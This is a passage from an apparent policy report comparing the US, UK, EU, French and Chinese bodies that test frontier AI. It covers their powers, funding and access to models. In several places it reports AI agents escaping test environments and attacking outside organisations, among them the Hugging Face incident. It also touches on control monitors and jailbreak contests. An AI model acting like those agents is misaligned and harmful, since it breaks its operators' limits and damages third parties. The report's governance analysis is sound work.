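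The members worked on five subjects: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and the safety and security of models. There were more than 290 members by the time they first met in person, in December 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* lists the work they presented, all of which concerned methods rather than judgements of particular models. One group had studied a template that organisations could use to report voluntarily how they manage risk. Another had looked for better ways to evaluate whether models help people misuse chemistry and biology, and a third had assessed the difficulties of protecting models against deliberate misuse.

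In March 2025 NIST sent the members a new agreement. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a WIRED report, describes the changes. The agreement no longer included "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members, and members were to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". It also dropped work on labelling synthetic content, one of the original five subjects.

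The public then heard little until 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members and told existing ones to sign another amendment. The consortium now has six task groups. One writes "zero drafts", early versions of testing standards that NIST will pass to private standards bodies. Another works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on weaknesses in language models, such as leaks of sensitive information. NIST also said it was restarting the group on chemical and biological security, which had evidently lapsed.

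NIST had promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the agency had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST did publish a summary of the December 2024 meeting, so this is slightly harsh, but the summary gives topics more than findings. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the institute learned from the consortium's members.

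The four questions about control give a fairly clear answer here:

- NIST founded the consortium.
- NIST runs it, while members contribute expertise, products, data or models.
- NIST controls what members may say about it. Under the amended agreement, a member may describe the consortium publicly only in a set paragraph, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, and should send any planned op-ed to NIST for clearance.
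- NIST selects the members and sets the terms. It also sets the timetable, and in July 2026 it expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August.

The consortium is therefore a governmental body with mostly non-governmental members. The rule on public statements presumably covers only statements about the consortium, since METR publishes freely about AI companies. But a member who thought a task group was producing bad advice would find it hard to say so in public.

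### A new name and a different list of risks

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The institute became the industry's main government contact for testing. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also examine foreign models for backdoors, compare American AI with rivals' systems, and oppose foreign regulation that it considered burdensome to American technology.

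The last task fits poorly with the others because an institute that promotes American AI abroad has some reason to avoid embarrassing American developers. Critics make the same complaint about industry associations.

The original institute had a slightly different list of risks. Christina Knight, a former adviser there, told Lawfare that it worked on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and AI research and development, where the danger was that models would help build other models in harmful ways (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025, *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models*). The 2025 list doesn't name this last risk, although the words "such as" mean it could include it.

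Knight also argued that the government should test models because it had money, while many independent researchers lacked the computing power for thorough tests, even though companies and universities were already doing good research. This argument is weaker now, because the government no longer clearly has more money for testing than independent groups do. The institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because METR may spend its money over several years and the institute can borrow experts from other agencies.

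By March 2026, NIST slides listed the spread of AI through the American economy first among the institute's focus areas (NIST, 2026). The institute's newest name, CAISSI, matches an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly identical to the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". In American government documents, "SI" therefore does not mean a more powerful kind of system.

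### Testing by agreement

Under its first agreements, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, the institute planned to test the companies' models and, together with UK AISI, suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI emphasize national security more than the earlier ones did. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds international competition to the purposes of the testing and reports that the institute had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit its new instructions. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

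The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which few private evaluators could offer. Specialists from other agencies give feedback and can join evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the institute convenes. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the group began with experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. For example, a nuclear weapons expert could judge whether a model's answer comes close to a secret that a university tester has never seen.

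The public learns little about these tests. NIST's recently listed evaluations include one of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the institute's page has another of GLM-5.2. Both are Chinese models with downloadable weights, so the institute needed no agreement to test them. The Associated Press reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the institute had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed.

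The institute has also signed a smaller research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and another with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations of AI that the government buys. No outside body has the same responsibility for this work.

### Guidance for outside testers

The institute still publishes guidance. In October 2026 it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents do something nobody told them to do. NIST, NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) published them in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The guidance is for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision, so it applies to some independent evaluators as well as developers.

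It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents, without instruction from the operator or an attacker, take significant actions that compromise the limits the operator has set. The Hugging Face attack seems to qualify, because OpenAI had not told its agents to attack another company. The practices range from preparation and detection to recovery, and the last three, on reporting, are to coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly. If companies followed them, the government would get some of the information that the Frontier Model Forum's members now share only with each other. But a company that wants to keep an incident secret can ignore the advice.

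On 24 November the institute asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring uplift, the help that a model gives to someone attempting a task. The comment period runs until 22 February 2027. The draft addresses a gap in the International Network's July guidance, which left out uplift studies. Independent evaluators can use the finished version, and those who have run such studies can help improve the draft.

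### The August framework

In June 2026 Trump told officials to write tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack. In his executive order, he also asked companies to show powerful new models to the government before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

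*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) describes the White House's AI framework as a set of voluntary cybersecurity tests. The official it cites did not explain which measures the government would use or how it would report the results. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework gives the government 30 days to examine a frontier model. The benchmarks and the thresholds for deciding which models or results matter are classified. The framework's text is not classified, but the White House had not published it when it announced that the framework was finished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

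MLCommons hides half of its AILuminate prompts, which makes sense because developers shouldn't see the test questions, but it publishes the hazard categories and the thresholds for each grade. The government could probably publish similar categories and thresholds for hacking, perhaps in less detail, without revealing the questions.

Keeping the official benchmarks secret has an accidental benefit, because outside evaluators who can't see them can't copy their mistakes. Their own hacking tests are therefore more likely to catch what the government misses. But if an outside evaluator and the government disagreed about a model, nobody outside the government could find out why, whereas the three institutes were able to trace why their mathematics scores differed in 2024.

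### The White House accord

On 29 September, at the White House, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The text takes up one page, with a second for signatures. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explained, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control and audit:

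1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
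4. An independent committee of the board oversees the others, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

The accord creates no legal requirements or penalties, though it allows that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as an achievement in itself. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the six companies already had several of the practices in place, so they may have promised less than the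 four layers suggest.

The third layer has outside auditors examine the company's controls, which is a broader job than testing one model. If a company has a monitor meant to catch agents trying to reach the internet, for instance, the auditor would check whether it catches them and whether anyone responds to its alarms. But the auditor reports to the company's board. None of the four layers provides for sending the report to the government or the public, and none gives the US institute a task. The companies' regular meetings could also take over part of the institute's work on voluntary standards.

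Each company can also decide what counts as an adequate outside audit. OpenAI has already counted its November contracts with four evaluators towards the accord. The Associated Press reported that the administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies comply with it.

The companies in the accord are not quite the same as those in the institute's testing agreements or the Frontier Model Forum.

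| Company | Testing agreement announced by May 2026 | Signed the accord | Member of the Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
| Amazon | No | No | Yes |

Only three companies are in all three arrangements. Meta promised to have an outsider check its controls but had no announced agreement to let the government test its models. Microsoft had an announced testing agreement but had not promised an outside check.

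### Who the institute reports to

The institute's director lost the job in April, within days of being hired, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce Department official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men about six months earlier to run the institute together.

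Two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's staff informally reported to a White House office, and the agency published the story on 8 November. Critics worried that the White House might politicise decisions on subjects such as bioweapons, or that the institute would change or soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and perhaps more money. OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give the institute more influence and money.

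The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. It said in a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned his science advisers to report on risks, and that he would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI".

The evidence for political interference is still weak. The sources were anonymous, and none of the reports describes the White House changing a finding. The institute's missing reports on models are a better-supported concern, because without them outsiders can no longer compare its conclusions with their own. If the institute published them regularly, an informal reporting line would matter less, since outsiders could more easily notice unexplained changes.

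### Who does which task

The relation between the institute and outside bodies is different for each task.

| Task | US institute | Outside bodies | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing unreleased models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Tests under voluntary agreements, partly in classified settings | Evaluators test with the companies' permission | Overlap |
| Assessing automated AI research and loss of control | No published assessments among its recent work | METR and Apollo Research | Probably substitution |
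| Checking a company's internal controls | Its agreements cover models | Outside auditors, under the accord | Substitution |
| Investigating incidents | Asks companies to notify the government | METR and Redwood Research, by invitation | Substitution |
| Writing guidance on testing | Drafts it and asks for comments | Comment on it, and help through the consortium | Complement |
| Testing downloadable Chinese models | Looks for security flaws and compares them with American models | Anyone can test them | Overlap, sometimes duplication |
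| Telling the public how safe American models are | Has stopped publishing its reports | Evaluators and raters publish theirs | Substitution |

The government institute and non-governmental evaluators use different evidence when they test for dangerous abilities such as hacking. The institute has government experts and models without safeguards, while an evaluator such as METR may learn more about how a company uses its models internally. Their work could be complementary if they exchanged results. The institute can learn from what evaluators publish, but evaluators learn much less from the institute while it keeps its own findings private.

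The judgement on AI research is the least certain, because the institute may be doing such work under its agreements without disclosing it. The evidence is clearer for internal controls, since the accord specifically assigns that work to outsiders. In both cases, the government left the work to private evaluators without showing that they would do it better.

The institute's testing of Chinese models comes closest to duplicating work done outside government, because a university could run the same public benchmarks on them. Its search for hidden malicious behaviour is more distinctive, because government security agencies may know better what to look for.

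### What Congress might change

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. As Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would therefore give the government a firmer role in testing than the US institute now has.

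Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, which could leave outside bodies considerable room to define good practice. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would give the government much more leverage to get access, while private evaluators might still have to ask for it. The evaluators' role would depend largely on whether the regulator ran its own tests or accepted outside reports.

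The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, much as METR's team now works inside Anthropic. The government would then no longer depend on private evaluators to see how a company makes its decisions. If companies still admitted private evaluators once they had to admit official ones, the two groups could use similar evidence to check each other's conclusions. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

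## The United Kingdom and the European Union

UK AISI has far more money than the US institute, but neither has the legal power to make a company hand over a model. The European Commission's AI Office is a regulator, and since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand information, test models and fine developers. Britain helps outside evaluators mostly by funding and equipping them, while the EU gives companies a legal reason to use those evaluators.

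### UK AISI's money and staff

The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say over how many years. Spread over three years, the new money would raise the annual budget to about £106 million.

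The institute does much of its testing itself. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts in London trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they tried a custom algorithm.

In late November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were highly uncertain. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

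### Grants, tools and joint tests

The Alignment Project funds research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. The project can also offer researchers computing power, and the institute's own alignment team helps them plan their work.

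*The Alignment Project* receives public money from UK AISI, two British research funders (UKRI and ARIA), and the Canadian and Australian institutes. Its other backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR and several smaller funds. OpenAI and Microsoft joined after the government first advertised the project in 2025. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

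UK AISI oversees project selection, and a board of experts advises the programme. OpenAI said that its money would affect only how many of the vetted teams got funding, not which projects won, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. This is believable for the first round, because the institute was already awarding the grants when OpenAI's contribution became public. Companies also have less control under this arrangement than they have over the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum manages.

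The main weakness is unreliable funding. Particle.news reported that a second round would open in the summer of 2026, but the institute now considers a similar programme unlikely this year. It does expect to offer other academic grants. A university group can finish a study with a single grant, but it would struggle to build a permanent testing team with one.

The AI Security Institute's free software may have a longer-lasting effect. Its evaluation program, Inspect, gives a model its tasks, lets it use tools, records what it does and scores the results. A small evaluator that uses Inspect can spend its time designing good tests instead of writing this software itself. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. In June 2026 the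 institute released more of the software behind its evaluations.

The shared use of Inspect is a clear case of complementary work, but it could make evaluators' errors more similar. If Inspect scored a certain kind of answer incorrectly, every evaluator using it could report the same wrong result. The source code is public, so outsiders can look for such faults. Evaluators could also rerun a small sample of each important test in different software, which would take much less work than maintaining two complete systems.

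UK AISI also works with outsiders on particular tests. Its partners include METR and the British AI company Faculty. In 2025 the institute supported a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to trick AI agents into breaking their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. A small government team could not have tried so many different attacks by hand, and the institute's involvement may have given the contest more influence on official testing.

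### Shared staff and company support

UK AISI hired many of its senior people from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI. Between them, chief scientist Geoffrey Irving and research director Chris Summerfield have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

Such people know how companies train models, where mistakes tend to happen and which questions a company might prefer not to answer. Some later take this knowledge to British start-ups. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton describes their time in government as a "tour of duty" and counts their move to start-ups among the institute's benefits to the British economy.

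The same movement can create conflicts of interest. An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to avoid offending it. Contractors can also form ties to developers. Accenture, now Anthropic's partner for embedded evaluation, bought Faculty in January for about $1 billion.

The government also accepts help from AI developers for work outside the Alignment Project. OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from UK AISI, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The full amount is about three times UK AISI's annual budget, although the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value.

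None of this shows that UK AISI has softened a finding, and there is some evidence that it hasn't. In a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including some that could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. A minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch. Anthropic helps fund the Alignment Project, but this evidently did not stop the institute from finding weaknesses in the company's models.

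The peer complained that Anthropic released the model anyway. The company may have fixed the weaknesses first or judged the remaining risk acceptable, but the institute could not have stopped the release in either case.

Dependence on companies for access is probably more serious than dependence on them for money. The British government could easily replace OpenAI's £5.6 million if the company withdrew it, but UK AISI could not buy a substitute for OpenAI's next model if the company withheld it.

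### Access without a legal right

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) notes that Anthropic had also declined to submit another model within the previous month.

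The restriction lasted 17 days. On 12 October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Many models go from final testing to release in a few weeks, so even a brief delay could push a pre-deployment test past the model's release.

In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, of independent verification of safety claims and of compulsory incident reporting. The MPs praised UK AISI but pointed out that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee action when the institute's assessment differed from a company's.

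Burnham accepted some of this. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles for an international agreement, including that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. He told MPs that these experts might be embedded in the companies. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with evaluation, but did not propose to compel them.

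Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the business committee, reminded Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's report. The prime minister's principles do not settle whether a company could also redact evidence in reports by experts working under an international agreement.

In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that if Britain acted alone, it might lose access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The risk is real, because Britain is a fairly small market and most frontier developers are American or Chinese. A British law might not have solved the September problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced a British order and a conflicting American request.

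But his argument is weaker against other parts of the committee's list. A duty to report serious incidents, for instance, would not require a company to delay a launch or give anyone an unreleased model.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a different way to make outside testing more common. UK AISI would help define what evaluators of AI for critical infrastructure must be able to do, and the UK's national accreditation service would certify those that qualified. Public bodies could then buy evaluations from a list of approved firms. Having customers other than AI developers might make the evaluators more independent. The proposal would do little to get the most advanced unreleased models tested, since a hospital or power company can only commission tests of systems it can use.

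### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into other companies' products. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

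These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now:

- demand documents and other information from a developer
- evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it, and request access to the model and its source code
- require a developer to reduce a risk
- restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have it withdrawn
- fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

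The Office may order an evaluation only to judge compliance when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. Its position is still much stronger than UK AISI's, because a developer that refuses access risks a fine.

### When companies must use outside evaluators

The rule that an outsider must test every powerful model comes from the Code of Practice, not the AI Act itself. The Code is a voluntary document that independent experts drafted with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, and companies that do not sign must show compliance another way.

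Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing models, along with suitable information security. A company can do without them in two cases:

1. The new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment. It must not raise materially different risks or score higher on relevant tests, and the company must know of no other change that would make it more dangerous.
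2. The company looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, but could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception avoids some duplication, since a slightly cheaper version of an old model may not need a full set of new tests. But the company makes the initial comparison, and a weak test could make two models look equally safe when they are not.

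The second exception is more worrying because there are few qualified evaluators. Suppose a developer advertises for someone to test whether its model could escape human control, but METR and Apollo are busy and no other applicant has enough experience. The developer can then release the model without an outside test of that risk, provided it meets the Code's other requirements. British grants and software could help more groups become qualified, which would make this exception less common, but the EU has no control over British spending.

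The Code also requires signatories to report to the AI Office on their risk assessments and include the outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows. A company that used no outside evaluator must explain why. The White House accord has no such requirement. After release, signatories must give enough outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with fewer safeguards. This could help academics and small non-profits that could not otherwise afford to run large tests.

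A company can still choose and pay its evaluator. The Code reduces this problem by letting evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, but it does not guarantee them another contract after a critical report.

### Experts who work for the AI Office

The AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office. The European Commission selects up to 60 members through an open call. Members need up-to-date expertise in AI and must be independent of any AI developer. The Commission must balance the panel by gender and geography.

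The panel can send the Office a formal alert if it suspects a model poses a specific risk across the EU. An alert can lead to an official evaluation, which gives these academics more influence than the scientists in the IDAIS dialogues have. The Commission can appoint panel members to carry out such an evaluation. The independence rule reduces conflicts of interest, but it may exclude some of the people who know most about how companies train their newest models. UK AISI made the opposite choice when it recruited its senior staff.

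The Office also buys technical help. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for six contracts worth about €9 million in total. Five covered particular dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and the sixth was for software to test agents. The Office also relies on METR, so it depends partly on the same evaluators that companies use. It should therefore check whether a contractor has also worked for the developer under examination.

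### The OpenAI and Anthropic cases

The AI Office's first serious use of its new powers concerns the agents that broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Office had sent questions to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and to Anthropic about a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. The Office had already judged the documents volunteered by the companies to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

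As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It could open formal investigations that month, though *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the decision might slip into January. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

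Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some argue that an exemption for research protects the companies, because the agents escaped during tests. The Act does exclude research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But it can also apply before release, since a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold.

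If the exemption applies, the AI Office may be unable to investigate some of the most worrying accidents. Outsiders would depend on the company to publish information or invite evaluators in, as they did after the Hugging Face attack.

### France's federation of public bodies

France has its own institute as well as a share in the EU's system. The government announced INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, in January 2025. It did not create a new legal body but brought together four existing ones:

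- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory
- PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms for regulators.

The national security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for businesses steer the institute. INESIA is therefore a network, but a governmental one.

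This design quickly gave France experienced staff who already held public jobs, so the institute had less need to recruit from AI companies. It also gives outsiders fewer opportunities to take part than the British model does. LNE already has testing laboratories and Inria already does research, so INESIA has less reason to fund new groups for these tasks. University researchers can take part through joint projects with Inria, but no member institution represents a civil-society group that wants INESIA to test for discrimination.

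INESIA's work may overlap with that of independent evaluators where both test the same models. Their work could become complementary if INESIA shared its methods or commissioned tests from non-government evaluators.

### What a legal duty changes

UK AISI and outside bodies complement each other in research and tools, and their work overlaps when they test the same unreleased models. For checks inside companies, METR and other outside evaluators substitute for the government, because no British authority can demand entry and these evaluators go in by invitation. A law could let UK AISI do this work, but the institute would still need people who could interpret what they found.

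In the EU, developers' duty to use outside evaluators or explain their absence makes the roles of evaluators and the AI Office more firmly complementary. Evaluators get work and access partly because the Office can punish developers that break the rules, and the Office gets reports it might not have the staff to produce. The duty also makes it harder for a company to quietly stop using outside evaluators.

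The effect depends on how strictly the Office treats those explanations. If it accepted every claim that no qualified evaluator was available, European companies and their American competitors could keep choosing when to allow outside evaluations. The Office could discourage weak excuses by publishing how often companies use each exception and appointing its own experts to test some of the models that had no outside evaluation.

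## China

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the government institutes. Eight universities, laboratories and think tanks launched it in Paris in February 2025. Its Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). France's INESIA is also a network, but it consists of public bodies and two government offices openly steer it, whereas it is much less clear who directs CnAISDA.

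The English name puts safety before development, and the Chinese name reverses the order. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the British institute's 2025 name change from "Safety" to "Security" would barely show in Chinese.

### How CnAISDA came about

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) uses dozens of interviews to trace the origins of CnAISDA. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since the late 2010s. After Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the Bletchley summit, which China attended, several well-connected Chinese experts wanted an equivalent.

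The idea came up publicly in June 2024, on a panel at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). A month later the Communist Party's leadership set out its plans for the next five years, which included a system for supervising AI safety. The plans did not specify which risks the system should cover.

Several groups then seemed to compete for the role of national institute. New organisations appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and DigiChina found a website from September 2024 that used CnAISDA's Chinese name but listed no people or institutions. When the International Network first met that November, Elmgren and Guest pointed out in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that China was not a member and still had no institute.

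CnAISDA finally appeared at a side event of the Paris AI summit. A Chinese vice premier led the official delegation, which kept a low profile, and research institutions announced the new body, according to Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*. The guests included people from the Frontier Model Forum and the Future of Life Institute.

The founding document proposed that the United Nations be the main forum for AI governance and that safety institutes around the world discuss common risks and share good practice. It also called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might endanger humanity.

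Four people stand out among the experts behind CnAISDA:

- Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing about advanced AI, "we are going to be eliminated".
- Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet.
- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been CnAISDA's main public advocate.
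- Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks.

Yao and Xue also take part in the IDAIS dialogues. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are both at Tsinghua.

### What it does

Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in international discussions, and that it also advised the government. The British and American institutes take part in such discussions too, but they also test models and do technical research. CnAISDA did not appear to be set up for either task. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later article by the same researchers in AI Frontiers, reported that by October 2025 CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff or budget of its own, and that its website was only in English, which makes sense for a body whose main audience is foreign.

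Its most visible activities since the launch have been meetings. In July 2025 it organised a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the conference's first main session explicitly about safety. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that the head of one member institution, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), warned there that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

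A year later CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting on evaluating frontier AI and setting standards for it. More than 70 people attended, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea. Yao described the risks of misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". Researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented work on benchmarks and on a model for judging how mature an organisation's safety practices are. This account comes from *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), published by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, one of the event's co-hosts.

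As the meeting illustrates, CnAISDA's members do the research, and CnAISDA gives them a place to present it to foreigners. A British official who wants to discuss testing methods with Chinese experts can approach one body instead of eight, but any technical cooperation would have to involve the members.

### Who controls it

More is known about CnAISDA's founders than about any other aspect of it. The eight founders were Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a research body under the industry ministry. CCID was a surprising choice because it had done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent the interests of industry.

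The founders had official support. The Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) mentioned government backing right after the launch. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, became the first official to confirm it publicly. Singer and colleagues had already thought the Commission might be the sponsor. Huo's statement shows that the government supports CnAISDA, but it doesn't establish which office can give it instructions.

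CnAISDA has no budget of its own, so its members presumably pay for its events. There is no public rule on who approves its statements or who could dissolve it.

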